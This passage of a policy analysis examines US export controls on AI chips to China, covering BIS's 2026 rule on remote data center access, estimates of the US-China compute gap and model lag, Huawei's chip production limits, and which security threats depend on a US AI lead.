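Businesses have nearly the opposite worry, that the rule makes them responsible for facts they can't easily establish. Data centers, chip exporters and foreign factories must perform "robust" checks on their customers. A data center has to identify the real users behind any reseller, trace their owners, add up the TPP that goes to Chinese companies and notice when a customer changes its work. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider keeping Chinese customers' compute separate from everyone else's. That could leave chips in one pool idle while customers wait for the other.

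A large cloud company can spread these costs over millions of customers and already has a legal department. A small operator in Thailand may find it cheaper to refuse anyone with a connection to China, including customers whose rentals would be far below the threshold. A business made the same prediction about the 2022 rule. Such refusals would make the rule stricter in practice than as written, and the customers refused would have no license decision to appeal.

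Some of the vagueness will probably disappear. Morrison Foerster names the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites as the main points for industry to comment on, and BIS could answer many of the hard cases above with a page of examples. But Chinese renters could also use a clear definition of "linked" to work out exactly how far apart to keep their clusters.

The complaint about retroactivity is harder to fix. A Malaysian operator that bought chips lawfully in 2025 and signed a five-year contract with a Chinese customer relied on a position BIS had held since 2009. It now has 90 days to get permission to continue. BIS has not made the original sale illegal, and the stated penalty applies to future chips, but the operator may have to break its contract or give up its next purchase. In the same document, BIS makes claims about the legal status of earlier data centers that served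 Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster considers those claims "contestable." If BIS treated some past rentals as violations, the operators would face a more serious problem than the 90-day deadline.

BIS had a strong practical reason to include existing services. Many Chinese companies hold long contracts, so a rule covering only new ones would have left the largest clusters in place for years. Compensation for broken contracts or a longer transition could have reduced the unfairness, but a longer transition would also have given Chinese developers time to finish another training run.

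Finally, critics can question whether BIS had the power to issue this rule. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* linked the bill's passage in the House to what many saw as a gap in BIS's authority. If BIS already had the power, the bill would seem largely unnecessary. But BIS has not claimed the broad power in the bill. It regulates shipments and transfers of chips according to their intended use, as it has done for Chinese supercomputers since 2022.

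That answer is convincing for new shipments. It is weaker for a data center that bought its chips years ago and has changed nothing since, because there is no new shipment or transfer to license. This may be why BIS threatened to cut such operators off from future chips rather than fine them for continuing.

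## Whether less computing power holds back Chinese AI

The first premise in the case for stricter rules is that compute determines who has the strongest AI. The US has about five to nine times as much compute as China, by recent estimates, yet the best Chinese models are only months behind the best American ones. If such a large gap in compute has so little effect on the models, widening the compute gap may not achieve much.

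But developers use compute for several purposes, and a shortage affects some of them much more than others.

### What a shortage affects

A shortage of computing power probably affects the final training run of a new model least. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that set new records, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. A large Chinese company can rent enough chips for one such run, as Tencent's order in Japan shows.

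Before that run, though, researchers train many smaller models to compare data, designs and training methods, and most of their ideas fail. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an example of how an AI developer might report its use of compute, with 64% going to research on stronger models and 19% to serving customers. These figures are illustrative, and the real split could be quite different.

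Extra compute speeds up research, but not in proportion, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) estimates that a leading American developer has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese one, and that this might make its research 1.9 times as fast. This implies that research speed grows roughly with the square root of compute, which is a rule of thumb that nobody has measured well.

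A company with half the chips can answer about half as many requests with the same model, so it has to turn customers away, charge more or offer a smaller model. Losing customers can also slow its research. Nathan Lambert argues in *My bets on open models, mid-2026*, an article in the Interconnects newsletter, that further investment depends on real revenue from AI, and that companies with closed models may be able to train them directly on user feedback.

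Developers also use AI to build the next AI. Software agents write code, propose experiments and analyze the results. Each agent occupies chips while it works, just as a customer does, and the experiments need chips as well. Parrack puts the American advantage in total compute at about nine to one, enough to run about nine times as many AI workers of equal ability. If China spent half its compute on research and the US matched that amount, the US would have 17 times as much left for everything else:

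(9 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = 17

So a shortage of computing power currently does the most damage to serving users, and it will hurt research more as AI takes over more of the work. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026), by the China analysts Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds, describes two camps that disagree about how much this matters. Anthropic and many supporters of tight controls believe that AI may soon build its own successors without human help, and that the US has a limited time to use its compute lead before then. Nvidia's Jensen Huang considers AI building its successors another step in normal AI development. A lead of a few months at the critical moment could be decisive if the first camp is right, but if Huang is right, a rival that far behind can catch up later.

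### Evidence that Chinese developers are short of compute

Some Chinese developers say they need more chips. IFP quotes DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, as saying that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem." CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* cites a 2023 interview in which Liang said that High-Flyer, the investment fund from which DeepSeek grew, had always wanted to run larger experiments and had therefore acquired as much computing power as it could.

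Chinese companies behave as if they were short of chips. This is stronger evidence than their statements, because a developer might exaggerate a shortage to excuse a weak model or to put pressure on Washington. The companies sign rental contracts for five to seven years, buy servers from smugglers and send engineers abroad with suitcases of hard drives. Their domestic alternatives are small by American standards. According to Cottier's *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Huawei's AI data center in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

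Export controls are only one cause of China's shortage of computing power. In written testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan blamed both the controls and a lack of capital, and said that start-ups suffered most. Alibaba, one of the richest Chinese developers, planned to invest just over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone.

AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* helps separate the two causes. The group, which also wrote the AI 2027 forecasts, tentatively estimates that compute costs Chinese companies about 60% more than it would without the controls. It also cites reports that they spent about a quarter as much on AI chips in 2025 as American companies did. Together these figures imply the following gap in new compute:

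4 (spending) × 1.6 (price) = 6.4

Without the higher price, the gap would still have been fourfold, so most of it seems to come from differences in spending. However, the controls may also have reduced spending, because companies can't buy chips that nobody will sell them, and they earn less to invest if their models are weaker.

The shortage also affects what Chinese companies try to build. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes how constraints on the industry and Beijing's priorities lead Chinese developers to compete on things other than having the most powerful model.

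### How far behind Chinese models are

Most measurements of China's lag compare open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, with closed models, which people can use only through the developer. The best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed models are American, so the comparison gives a rough idea of how far behind China is.

Epoch AI found that Chinese models lagged by an average of four months in the first part of 2026. It measured this with an index that combines many general benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing AI models. Epoch AI had earlier calculated a lag of three months.

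The lag is longer in cybersecurity, which matters more to the security case for chip controls than most of the skills that general benchmarks test. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 finding of a six-to-seven-month lag. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, found that two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The institute had measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025, so the Chinese models were catching up in its tests.

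The measured lag depends heavily on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open-weight models lagged by four to six months on public questions and eight to ten months on secret ones. Developers can prepare a model for questions they have seen, so the public tests probably make the lag look smaller than it is. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (November 2026), the writer Dan Wang puts the American lead at six to nine months.

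A lag in months doesn't measure how many copies of a model a company can run. In May 2025, RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year, but argued that the greater American advantage was in total compute. The prediction was too optimistic about China, judging by the lag in 2026, but the argument about compute still holds, because a country that could run seven times as many copies of an equally good model would still have an advantage.

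Comparisons of released models also miss whatever developers keep private. Fedasiuk (2026), in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, expects that China's most powerful models will stop being free to download. If so, open-weight models will no longer show how good the best Chinese AI is.

### Can better algorithms make up for fewer chips?

Developers keep finding ways to get more out of the same chips. According to Kaplan of Anthropic, this algorithmic progress has improved models more than compute has in recent years. Anthropic campaigns for tighter chip controls, so it had no obvious reason to overstate the role of algorithms.

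Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* cites Kaplan's data on three successive models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet. They were almost equally good at predicting text after the first stage of training, yet they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. Kaplan uses this comparison to show how much developers can gain from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks many times and training strengthens whatever worked.

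Some of the progress also comes from data and models that anyone, including developers in China, can download for free. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the published methods and public data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data improved training efficiency about 12-fold, and better models improved it 3.7-fold.

It doesn't follow that chips no longer matter. An efficiency gain works like a multiplier:

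effective compute = compute × algorithmic efficiency

If an American developer has six times the compute of a Chinese one and both adopt a method that doubles efficiency, the American developer still has six times as much effective compute. The Chinese developer would need methods six times as efficient as its rival's to cancel that advantage. But an improvement that both adopt still helps the Chinese developer reach last year's American level, which is one reason the lag in months can stay small while the compute gap is large.

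Many algorithmic improvements also help most at large scale. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) illustrates this with invented numbers. "Mixture of experts," a design that uses only part of a model for each piece of text, might make training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10^20 operations but four times as efficient in a run of 10^25. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of the efficiency gains it reconstructs, measured on a logarithmic scale, to two such improvements. One was the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data.

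*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), however, concludes that AI could continue to progress under hardware controls. It agrees that the transformer and mixture of experts depend on compute, but lists other important advances that help even when compute is very scarce. One is FlashAttention, which arranges calculations so that the chip wastes less time moving data to and from memory. But the paper's experiments used very small models, as did those of Patel and Han, whose largest runs used a ten-millionth of the 10^26 operations in a very large run. Neither set of experiments can show how much these methods would help a developer trying to beat the leading American models.

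Finally, finding new algorithms takes compute, because researchers have to test their ideas and, in reinforcement learning, the model has to generate many attempts. Kaplan himself calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. So a shortage of chips may slow the algorithmic progress that is supposed to make up for it, unless Chinese developers can use other people's results.

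### Can Chinese developers learn from American models instead?

Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's output, lets a developer build a model without repeating much of the research that went into the stronger one. The White House accused Moonshot of using it for Kimi K3. Anthropic said that Chinese rivals were rapidly closing the gap through unauthorized distillation (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping this, since the distilled models compete with its own products.

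If distillation explains why the lag is so small, chip rules alone will not make it much larger. Parrack calls the US lead "functionally illusory" as long as other countries can distill American models, steal their parameters or copy the secrets behind them. An opponent of stricter rules could add that blocking suspicious accounts costs the US economy much less than blocking chip sales.

But a developer that relies on distillation will tend to stay behind, because distillation teaches a model what another model can already do. It also doesn't provide the compute to run the finished model. Kimi K3 takes as many chips to run whether or not Moonshot trained it on Claude's answers.

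The two measures may also work better together. When American companies block distillation, Chinese developers have to run more experiments of their own, so a shortage of chips hurts them more. Anthropic asks for both measures in its scenarios for 2028, in which democracies gain a commanding lead only if they tighten controls on compute and disrupt distillation. There are signs that the combination has begun to work. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind because of export controls, immature Chinese chips and a crackdown on distillation.

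### What the lag would have been without controls

After four years of US controls, Chinese models are only about four months behind on general benchmarks. Opponents take this as proof that the controls fail, but supporters can reply that China might otherwise be level or ahead. Neither side can observe what would have happened without the controls.

China's lag behind the US in AI has neither grown, as supporters of the controls might have hoped, nor closed, so its history doesn't settle whether less computing power holds China back. According to SemiAnalysis, the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V3 matched OpenAI's GPT-4o in December 2024, seven months after GPT-4o came out. Two years later, the lag is between four and nine months, depending on the test.

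Leakage makes these figures even harder to interpret. Smuggled and rented chips together probably supply almost half of China's compute, so the current lag shows how Chinese developers perform under leaky controls. Strict controls may widen it greatly. The leakage also means that supporters can't simply credit the controls with the current lag.

As a rough estimate, if the controls raise the price of compute by 60%, Chinese companies could have bought 1.6 times as much for the same money without them. By the square-root rule, their research would have been about 26% faster, gaining them three extra months of progress each year. At that rate, they could have closed the gap on general benchmarks in a little over a year. They would probably have needed longer, because developers have less to copy from the leaders as they catch up.

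The calculation also leaves out effects that are hard to quantify. Wang notes that Chinese researchers move to American companies partly because they can use much more compute there, so the controls may deprive China of talent as well as chips. But a shortage can also push developers to look for more efficient methods, and they keep any they find if chips become plentiful again.

### How much stricter rules could widen the gap

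Rhodium Group compares two policies the US might follow. For each, it divides the compute installed in the US by all the compute Chinese companies can use, wherever it is.

In the first scenario, President Trump makes a deal with China under which Chinese companies rent American chips through the large US cloud companies. In the second, the administration and Congress strictly enforce controls on smuggling and remote access and withdraw the licenses for selling H200s to China. Each scenario has two versions for 2030, depending on how quickly China can expand its own chip production.

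| Policy | US compute advantage in 2027 | In 2030, if Chinese production grows slowly | In 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deal on rentals through US cloud companies | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Rhodium estimates that strict enforcement would double the gap in computing power in 2027, from 6 times to 12 times. The square-root rule implies that halving China's compute would slow its research by about 30%, putting Chinese developers roughly three and a half months further behind for each year of full enforcement, before allowing for anything they copy. They could also serve only half as many users with the same models.

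Doubling the gap so quickly would take nearly perfect enforcement. Before the November rule, IFP forecast that China would have 8.8 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2027, including 2.8 million that it rents. Ending every rental would leave 6 million and widen the gap from sixfold to about ninefold. To make it twelvefold, the US would also have to block about 1.6 million of the 2.4 million H100-equivalents that China was forecast to add in 2027 through smuggling, licensed imports and its own factories. Enforcement can stop new smuggling, but it can't easily recover chips that are already in China. Rhodium and IFP may count compute differently, so this is only a rough check.

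Rhodium itself thinks the US will most likely take a muddled path between the two scenarios, because fear of Chinese retaliation and changing influences in the White House will keep it from committing to either. Nanos and colleagues report that the November rule is already having some effect. Some operators that rent to Chinese customers reportedly want to sell their Nvidia hardware, and lenders have paused financing for similar projects.

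The benefit of strict enforcement by 2030 depends heavily on how fast Chinese chip factories expand. If they expand slowly, strict enforcement would leave Chinese companies with less than a third of the compute they would get under a deal, assuming the US has the same amount in both cases. If they expand quickly, Chinese companies would have three-fifths as much compute as under a deal, and the US advantage would be smaller than it is now.

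## Whether chip controls speed up China's own chip industry

Opponents of stricter rules argue that the rules make Chinese chip factories expand faster. If so, stricter rules might give the US a bigger lead for a few years and a stronger competitor after that.

### The substitution argument

The argument has three steps:

1. Chinese companies that can't buy Nvidia's chips buy Chinese ones instead.
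2. Those sales pay for better chips and larger factories.
3. China becomes independent of American chips and starts selling its own to other countries.

Nvidia's Jensen Huang often argues this way. In October 2025, he said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to zero, adding, "I can't imagine any policymaker thinking that that's a good idea" (Ma, *Jensen Huang says Nvidia went from 95% market share in China*, 2025). In another interview, he said that giving up the market had "already largely backfired" (Tom's Hardware, *Jensen says Nvidia now has 'zero percent' market share in China*). By May 2026, he said that Nvidia had "largely conceded" China to Huawei (eWeek, *Jensen Huang*, 2026).

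Huang has a financial interest in this argument, and his "zero" leaves out the many Nvidia chips that Chinese companies rent abroad or buy from smugglers.

### Who buys Chinese chips, and why

Supporters of the controls reply that China wanted its own chip industry long before 2022 and would build one anyway. An industry association puts Chinese government funding for chips at well over $150 billion from 2014 through 2030, according to The Cipher Brief. CXMT, now China's leading maker of computer memory, was founded in 2016, according to SemiAnalysis. Beijing is unlikely to abandon these plans just because the US lets Nvidia sell more chips.

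But subsidies don't make private companies want Chinese chips. By Huang's figure, Nvidia once had 95% of the Chinese market, despite years of government support for its local competitors. Now Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent order from Huawei, which expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware.

Hugging Face, an AI model-sharing platform that Nvidia has agreed to buy, finds in *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* that China's chip development correlates closely with stronger US controls. The paper reports that Chinese developers have begun running strong models on Huawei and Cambricon chips, and training some on domestic chips. The correlation is hard to interpret because worldwide demand for AI chips rose sharply just after the first controls, so Chinese chipmakers would probably have grown anyway.

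The first step of the argument is therefore at least partly right. Beijing already wanted self-reliance before the controls, but they helped bring Chinese chipmakers customers that subsidies alone had not.

### How many chips China makes, and how good they are

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will nearly double its production of Ascend AI chips in 2026:

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips, 2025 | 800,000 | 4.5 million |
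| AI chips, 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Total compute of the 2026 chips, in H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |

Huawei's 2026 output thus amounts to less than 4% of Nvidia's in computing power. Gulf News' earlier report *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* put Huawei's 2026 target at up to 1.6 million dies, the pieces of silicon that hold a chip's circuits. Huawei's recent Ascend chips contain two dies each, so this would be at most about 800,000 chips. Epoch AI's higher figure matches a Wall Street Journal report of what Huawei expects to ship.

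Cambricon, a smaller Chinese chipmaker, aims to make 500,000 AI chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei makes about 80% of the AI compute China produces, which would put China's 2026 output at about 1.1 million H100-equivalents.

Huawei's best chip of 2026, the Ascend 950DT, is about half as fast as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Nvidia's B300, a Blackwell chip, is almost seven times as fast as the 950DT on 4-bit numbers. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's per-chip lead to reach about 17.5-fold in 2027. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, used the two companies' published plans to forecast a 17-fold lead.

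Huawei's chips are more competitive for some work than their speed suggests. If its 950DT costs about $20,000, as Epoch AI assumes, it can read as much data from memory per dollar as Nvidia's B300, which matters when a trained model generates answers. Huawei also makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its next system will join up to 8,192, compared with 72 in one of Nvidia's racks, although connections between distant chips may be slower.

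Software is a more serious handicap. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they couldn't complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. The controls may also help Huawei most with software. Developers who have no alternative to Ascend chips find bugs and report them to Huawei, and better software would make every chip Huawei sells more useful.

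### What limits production

Chip factories use lithography machines to print circuits onto discs of silicon called wafers. The US and its allies keep the most advanced of these machines out of China. SMIC, which makes most of Huawei's newest chips, therefore has to print fine patterns in several passes, which is slower, more expensive and riskier. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimeter, about half as many as the process TSMC will use for Nvidia's new Rubin chips. JP Morgan estimates that SMIC takes about eight months to turn a wafer into finished Huawei Ascend chips, while TSMC needs about three for similar technology, according to Tom's Hardware.

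Defects are a particular problem for AI chips because their dies are large. Epoch AI uses the example of a factory where 70% of phone chips with an area of 137 square millimeters work. With the same density of defects, the share of working dies of any other size would be roughly:

0.70^(area ÷ 137)

About 18% of dies would work if each were 665 square millimeters, the size Huawei used in 2025, compared with about 35% at 400 square millimeters, the size in the Ascend 950. Epoch AI thinks this is probably why Huawei made its dies smaller.

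For now, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) limits production even more. Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM before the US restricted it in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects them to use up the last of it in 2026. It estimates that Huawei's 1.5 million chips get their memory from these sources:

- **Slower memory that is not HBM:** 750,000 chips
- **The foreign stockpile and HBM smuggled in 2025:** 430,000 chips
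- **Chinese HBM:** 240,000 chips
- **HBM smuggled in 2026:** 80,000 chips

Even the figure for Chinese HBM may be too high. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume by late November, and that Huawei has not said where its supply comes from. *Huawei claims it has designed its way around HBM* (Peddie, 2026) reports that in December Huawei asked prospective buyers of its next chip, the Ascend 960DT, to bring their own HBM. Huawei has designed a new type of HBM with twice as many data connections as the latest standard, but it still needs a factory that can mass-produce it.

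These shortages weaken the second step of the substitution argument. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei admitted in September that its supply could not keep up with demand. A company that cannot fill its existing orders gains little from more customers in the short run. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) argues that a protected home market can pay for research and larger factories in the longer run. However, Huawei has far less to spend than Nvidia, its main competitor. Nvidia reported $107.6 billion in data center revenue in a single quarter, about nine times what Huawei expects from AI chips in all of 2026.

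Some of the money for China's expansion also has little to do with chip controls. CXMT's quarterly revenue grew from $160 million in early 2023 to $3.3 billion in late 2025, according to Futurum's *Escape Velocity*. Rhodium Group attributes much of the recent surge to a worldwide memory shortage. Foreign memory makers moved capacity to HBM for AI data centers, which drove up the price of the ordinary memory that CXMT sells.

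### A low and a high forecast

Rhodium Group estimates that production of Ascend chips in 2027 could range from 1.2 million to more than 6 million. In the low case, a quarter of China's advanced production capacity goes to these chips and few of the dies work. In the high case, half the capacity goes to them and half the dies work. The larger share of capacity doubles output, and the higher share of working dies multiplies it by another two and a half.

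At the average performance of Huawei's 2026 chips, the range would be about 0.7 to 3.5 million H100-equivalents. Even the high case is only about 15% of what Nvidia produced in 2026, and both cases depend on Huawei finding enough memory.

Epoch AI bases its estimate on memory supply and is much more pessimistic about China's output. It estimates that Huawei, using only Chinese HBM, would produce about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, while Nvidia would produce nearly 100 million. By contrast, Wccftech reports that the investment firm Bernstein expects China's AI chip output to exceed domestic demand. Futurum, a research and consulting firm, expects China to become self-sufficient in memory in 2027 or 2028. It claims that CXMT is already shipping HBM comparable to what SK Hynix sold in volume in 2024, which is hard to reconcile with Downing's report.

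So the forecasts differ mainly on how soon CXMT can make good HBM in large quantities and how many of SMIC's dies will work.

China could become less dependent on Nvidia without catching up to it. Epoch AI calculates that, in an optimistic scenario, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That would be less than a fifth of Nvidia's estimated output for 2028, but more than all the compute that IFP expects China to have at the end of 2027. At that level of output, China could meet much of its own demand.

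A large market share would not prove that China had reached this point, because if imports are blocked, Chinese companies can supply 90% of a market that is still severely short of chips. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* reports a forecast of that share.

Large exports, the third step of the argument, look further off. Huawei has tried to sell small quantities of Ascend chips in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Malaysia, but Rhodium Group writes that these efforts fizzled under the threat of an American backlash. Huawei's systems also need about 2.5 times as much electricity as Nvidia's for the same computing power. China has plenty of electricity, but many potential customers abroad don't. And while chips are scarce in China, each one Huawei exports leaves one fewer for Chinese developers.

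### What happened when the US allowed H200 sales

If chip controls push Chinese companies toward Huawei, relaxing the controls should bring some back to Nvidia. The US decision to license H200 sales tested this idea.

H200 sales to China started slowly. In July 2026, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far," according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 had entered mainland China by November.

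In July, *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban* (Zafar, 2026) reported that Beijing might let Chinese companies buy 200,000 chips, less than half of what they had requested. They had therefore asked for more than 400,000 and received less than a tenth of that.

The Chinese government was a major obstacle to H200 imports. It blocked them until the summer, when it began approving them case by case, according to James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) reports that ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 chips. Their US licenses reportedly allowed up to 100,000 each, but the companies had to keep most of the chips outside the mainland. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* adds that most were supposed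 to stay in Hong Kong, which doesn't have the electricity to run them.

Analysts quoted in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) thought Beijing wanted to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" without giving up on self-sufficiency. This suggests that Beijing lets in foreign chips to fill gaps that Chinese chipmakers can't, and reserves the rest of the market for Chinese chips. More US sales on those terms would give Chinese developers more compute without taking many customers from Huawei. The 40,000 H200s had less than 5% of the computing power of the chips Huawei was making that year.

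IFP, which supports strict controls, made a similar point about an earlier proposal to sell China the B30A, a more powerful Nvidia chip. Supporters argued that the sale would satisfy demand that Huawei would otherwise meet. IFP replied that Huawei could not make enough chips to meet that demand.

Nvidia's weaker H20 chip had disappointed before the H200 did. After the US licensed the H20 in 2025, sales came to only about $50 million in one quarter. Nvidia's finance chief blamed geopolitical tensions and competition in China, according to TrendForce. Nvidia seems to expect little improvement, since its forecast for the quarter after October 2026 assumes no revenue from selling AI chips for Chinese data centers, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

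The test is limited because Beijing may not have caused the whole delay. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) points out that American officials were also scrutinizing the sales. The US reversals on the H20 in 2025 had also given Beijing a good reason not to depend on American chips, so Beijing might have let its companies keep buying from Nvidia if the US had never imposed controls.

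The H200 sales show how Beijing responds to looser rules after four years of restrictions. They can't show whether the original controls were a mistake, but they are better evidence about the choice the US faces now.

### Why controls on chipmaking machines matter more

A ban on selling AI chips to China increases demand for Chinese chips, but a ban on selling chipmaking machines limits how many chips China can make and how good they are, regardless of demand. If Chinese factories could buy any machine they wanted, Huawei could use the money from customers it gained from Nvidia to expand rapidly. Without the machines, more of that money goes toward higher prices and less efficient production.

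CFR and Epoch AI attribute China's chip manufacturing problems largely to export controls on chipmaking equipment. Someone who fully accepts the argument that chip controls push China to make its own chips could therefore want the US to sell China more chips and less equipment. Huang's point about lost customers doesn't apply to equipment controls, because they don't stop Nvidia from selling anything.

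Controls on chipmaking machines can also push Chinese chipmakers to buy from domestic toolmakers. From mid-2024 to early 2026, sales in China fell by about 3% a year for the five leading foreign toolmakers and grew by 36% a year for China's five largest, according to Rhodium Group. YMTC, a Chinese memory maker that the US put on the Entity List in 2022, now reportedly gets more than half of its tools from Chinese suppliers. China has also set up a $47.5 billion fund for its chip industry.

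Foreign lithography machines are much harder to replace. Naura, the largest Chinese toolmaker, sells machines for nearly every other step in chipmaking, but Epoch AI doesn't expect China to produce its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030. Foreign companies still have about three-quarters of China's market for chipmaking equipment. They also maintain the machines already installed, and the MATCH Act, a bill before Congress, would restrict that maintenance.

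Huawei's long-term plan is to get around lithography by stacking two layers of circuits, which fits more transistors into the same area. Export controls don't cover many of the tools for this. Besi, a leading supplier, made 45% of its sales in China by the end of 2025, up from about 27% in the first half of that year. Huawei is trying the method on phone chips first and plans to use it in an Ascend chip in 2030. Large AI chips will be much harder to stack because they run hotter and contain more defects. If Huawei succeeds, controls on lithography will restrict its chips less than they do now.

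## Whether a larger US lead makes the US safer

Supporters of chip controls often merge the claim that the controls slow Chinese AI with the claim that slower Chinese AI makes the United States safer. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to AI chips and chipmaking tools the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. Even if that is right, it supports only the first claim. A longer lag would do little for US security if China could cause the same harm with older models.

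### What each threat requires

In its November 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security listed the uses of advanced AI that worry it, including weapons of mass destruction, advanced conventional weapons, cyber-espionage, cyberattacks and disinformation. Its 2023 rule also mentioned military planning. Some of these uses require the strongest model available or a great deal of compute, while others require only a good model and a few dozen chips.

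| Threat | Does it take the strongest model? | Does it take a lot of compute? |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons design | No | Yes, for detailed simulations |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Not for a state with its own experts | No |
| Finding unknown software flaws | Often | Yes, to search a lot of code |
| Routine hacking and disinformation | No | Only on a very large scale |
| Military planning | No | Usually not |
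| Analyzing intelligence | No | Yes, if there is a lot of material |

The US designed most of its nuclear arsenal in the 1970s and 1980s, on supercomputers far slower than a single H100. China already has nuclear weapons and could use more compute to improve them without test explosions. That work relies mostly on specialized physics programs, so a language model six months more advanced would add little.

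The main worry with chemical and biological weapons is that a model could guide people who lack the expertise to make them. Governments have their own chemists and biologists, so the danger depends less on which country leads in AI than on what safeguards a developer builds into a model and whether anyone can download the model and remove them.

A model may not have to be the best to be useful for military planning. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper on AI competition with China, reports that the Chinese military already buys commercial models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and support cyberattacks. These include DeepSeek's models, which are months behind the best American ones. Running a useful model doesn't take many chips either. Kimi K3 fits on 35 H100s, fewer than the 56 restricted chips that C4ADS traced to Chinese universities, and no realistic export control could keep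 an army from getting 35.

Anthropic argues that a government with a new model could field a capability such as autonomous targeting in "weeks, not years." That may be true of the software, but a drone swarm also needs drones, radios and trained crews. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* predicts that China will be strongest at applying AI, because it already outdoes the US in most advanced manufacturing. If so, China could get more military use out of a slightly weaker model.

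Intelligence analysis can take far more compute. An agency that wants to translate millions of intercepted calls needs chips in proportion to the number of calls, however good its model is. A national chip shortage might still not affect the agency much, because the Chinese government can give intelligence and military work priority over commercial uses such as chatbots and online shopping. In that case, chip controls would mostly affect civilian users, and would affect the military mainly by leaving it with weaker models.

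Hacking depends most on who has the best model. An attacker can use an unknown software flaw until someone fixes it, so it matters who finds it first. Anthropic cites its model Mythos Preview, which can find flaws and combine them into an attack without human help. The company gave selected partners access in April 2026, and the makers of the Firefox browser then fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. A Chinese developer with the same model might have given China's hackers the first chance to use those bugs.

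### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

In a joint statement on December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed," so any laboratory with a strong enough model could have found them first.

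Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government about the cryptography flaws before they told the public. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the findings prompted a warning from the National Security Agency (NSA) on December 2. The agency urged organizations to move to newer encryption standards, which the flaws don't affect. Both companies had planned to finish their own move in several years and now aim for the first half of 2027.

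A discoverer that wanted to spy would have told nobody. It could have looked for ways to read other countries' messages while those countries still trusted their encryption. Switching standards later would not have protected messages the spy had already recorded.

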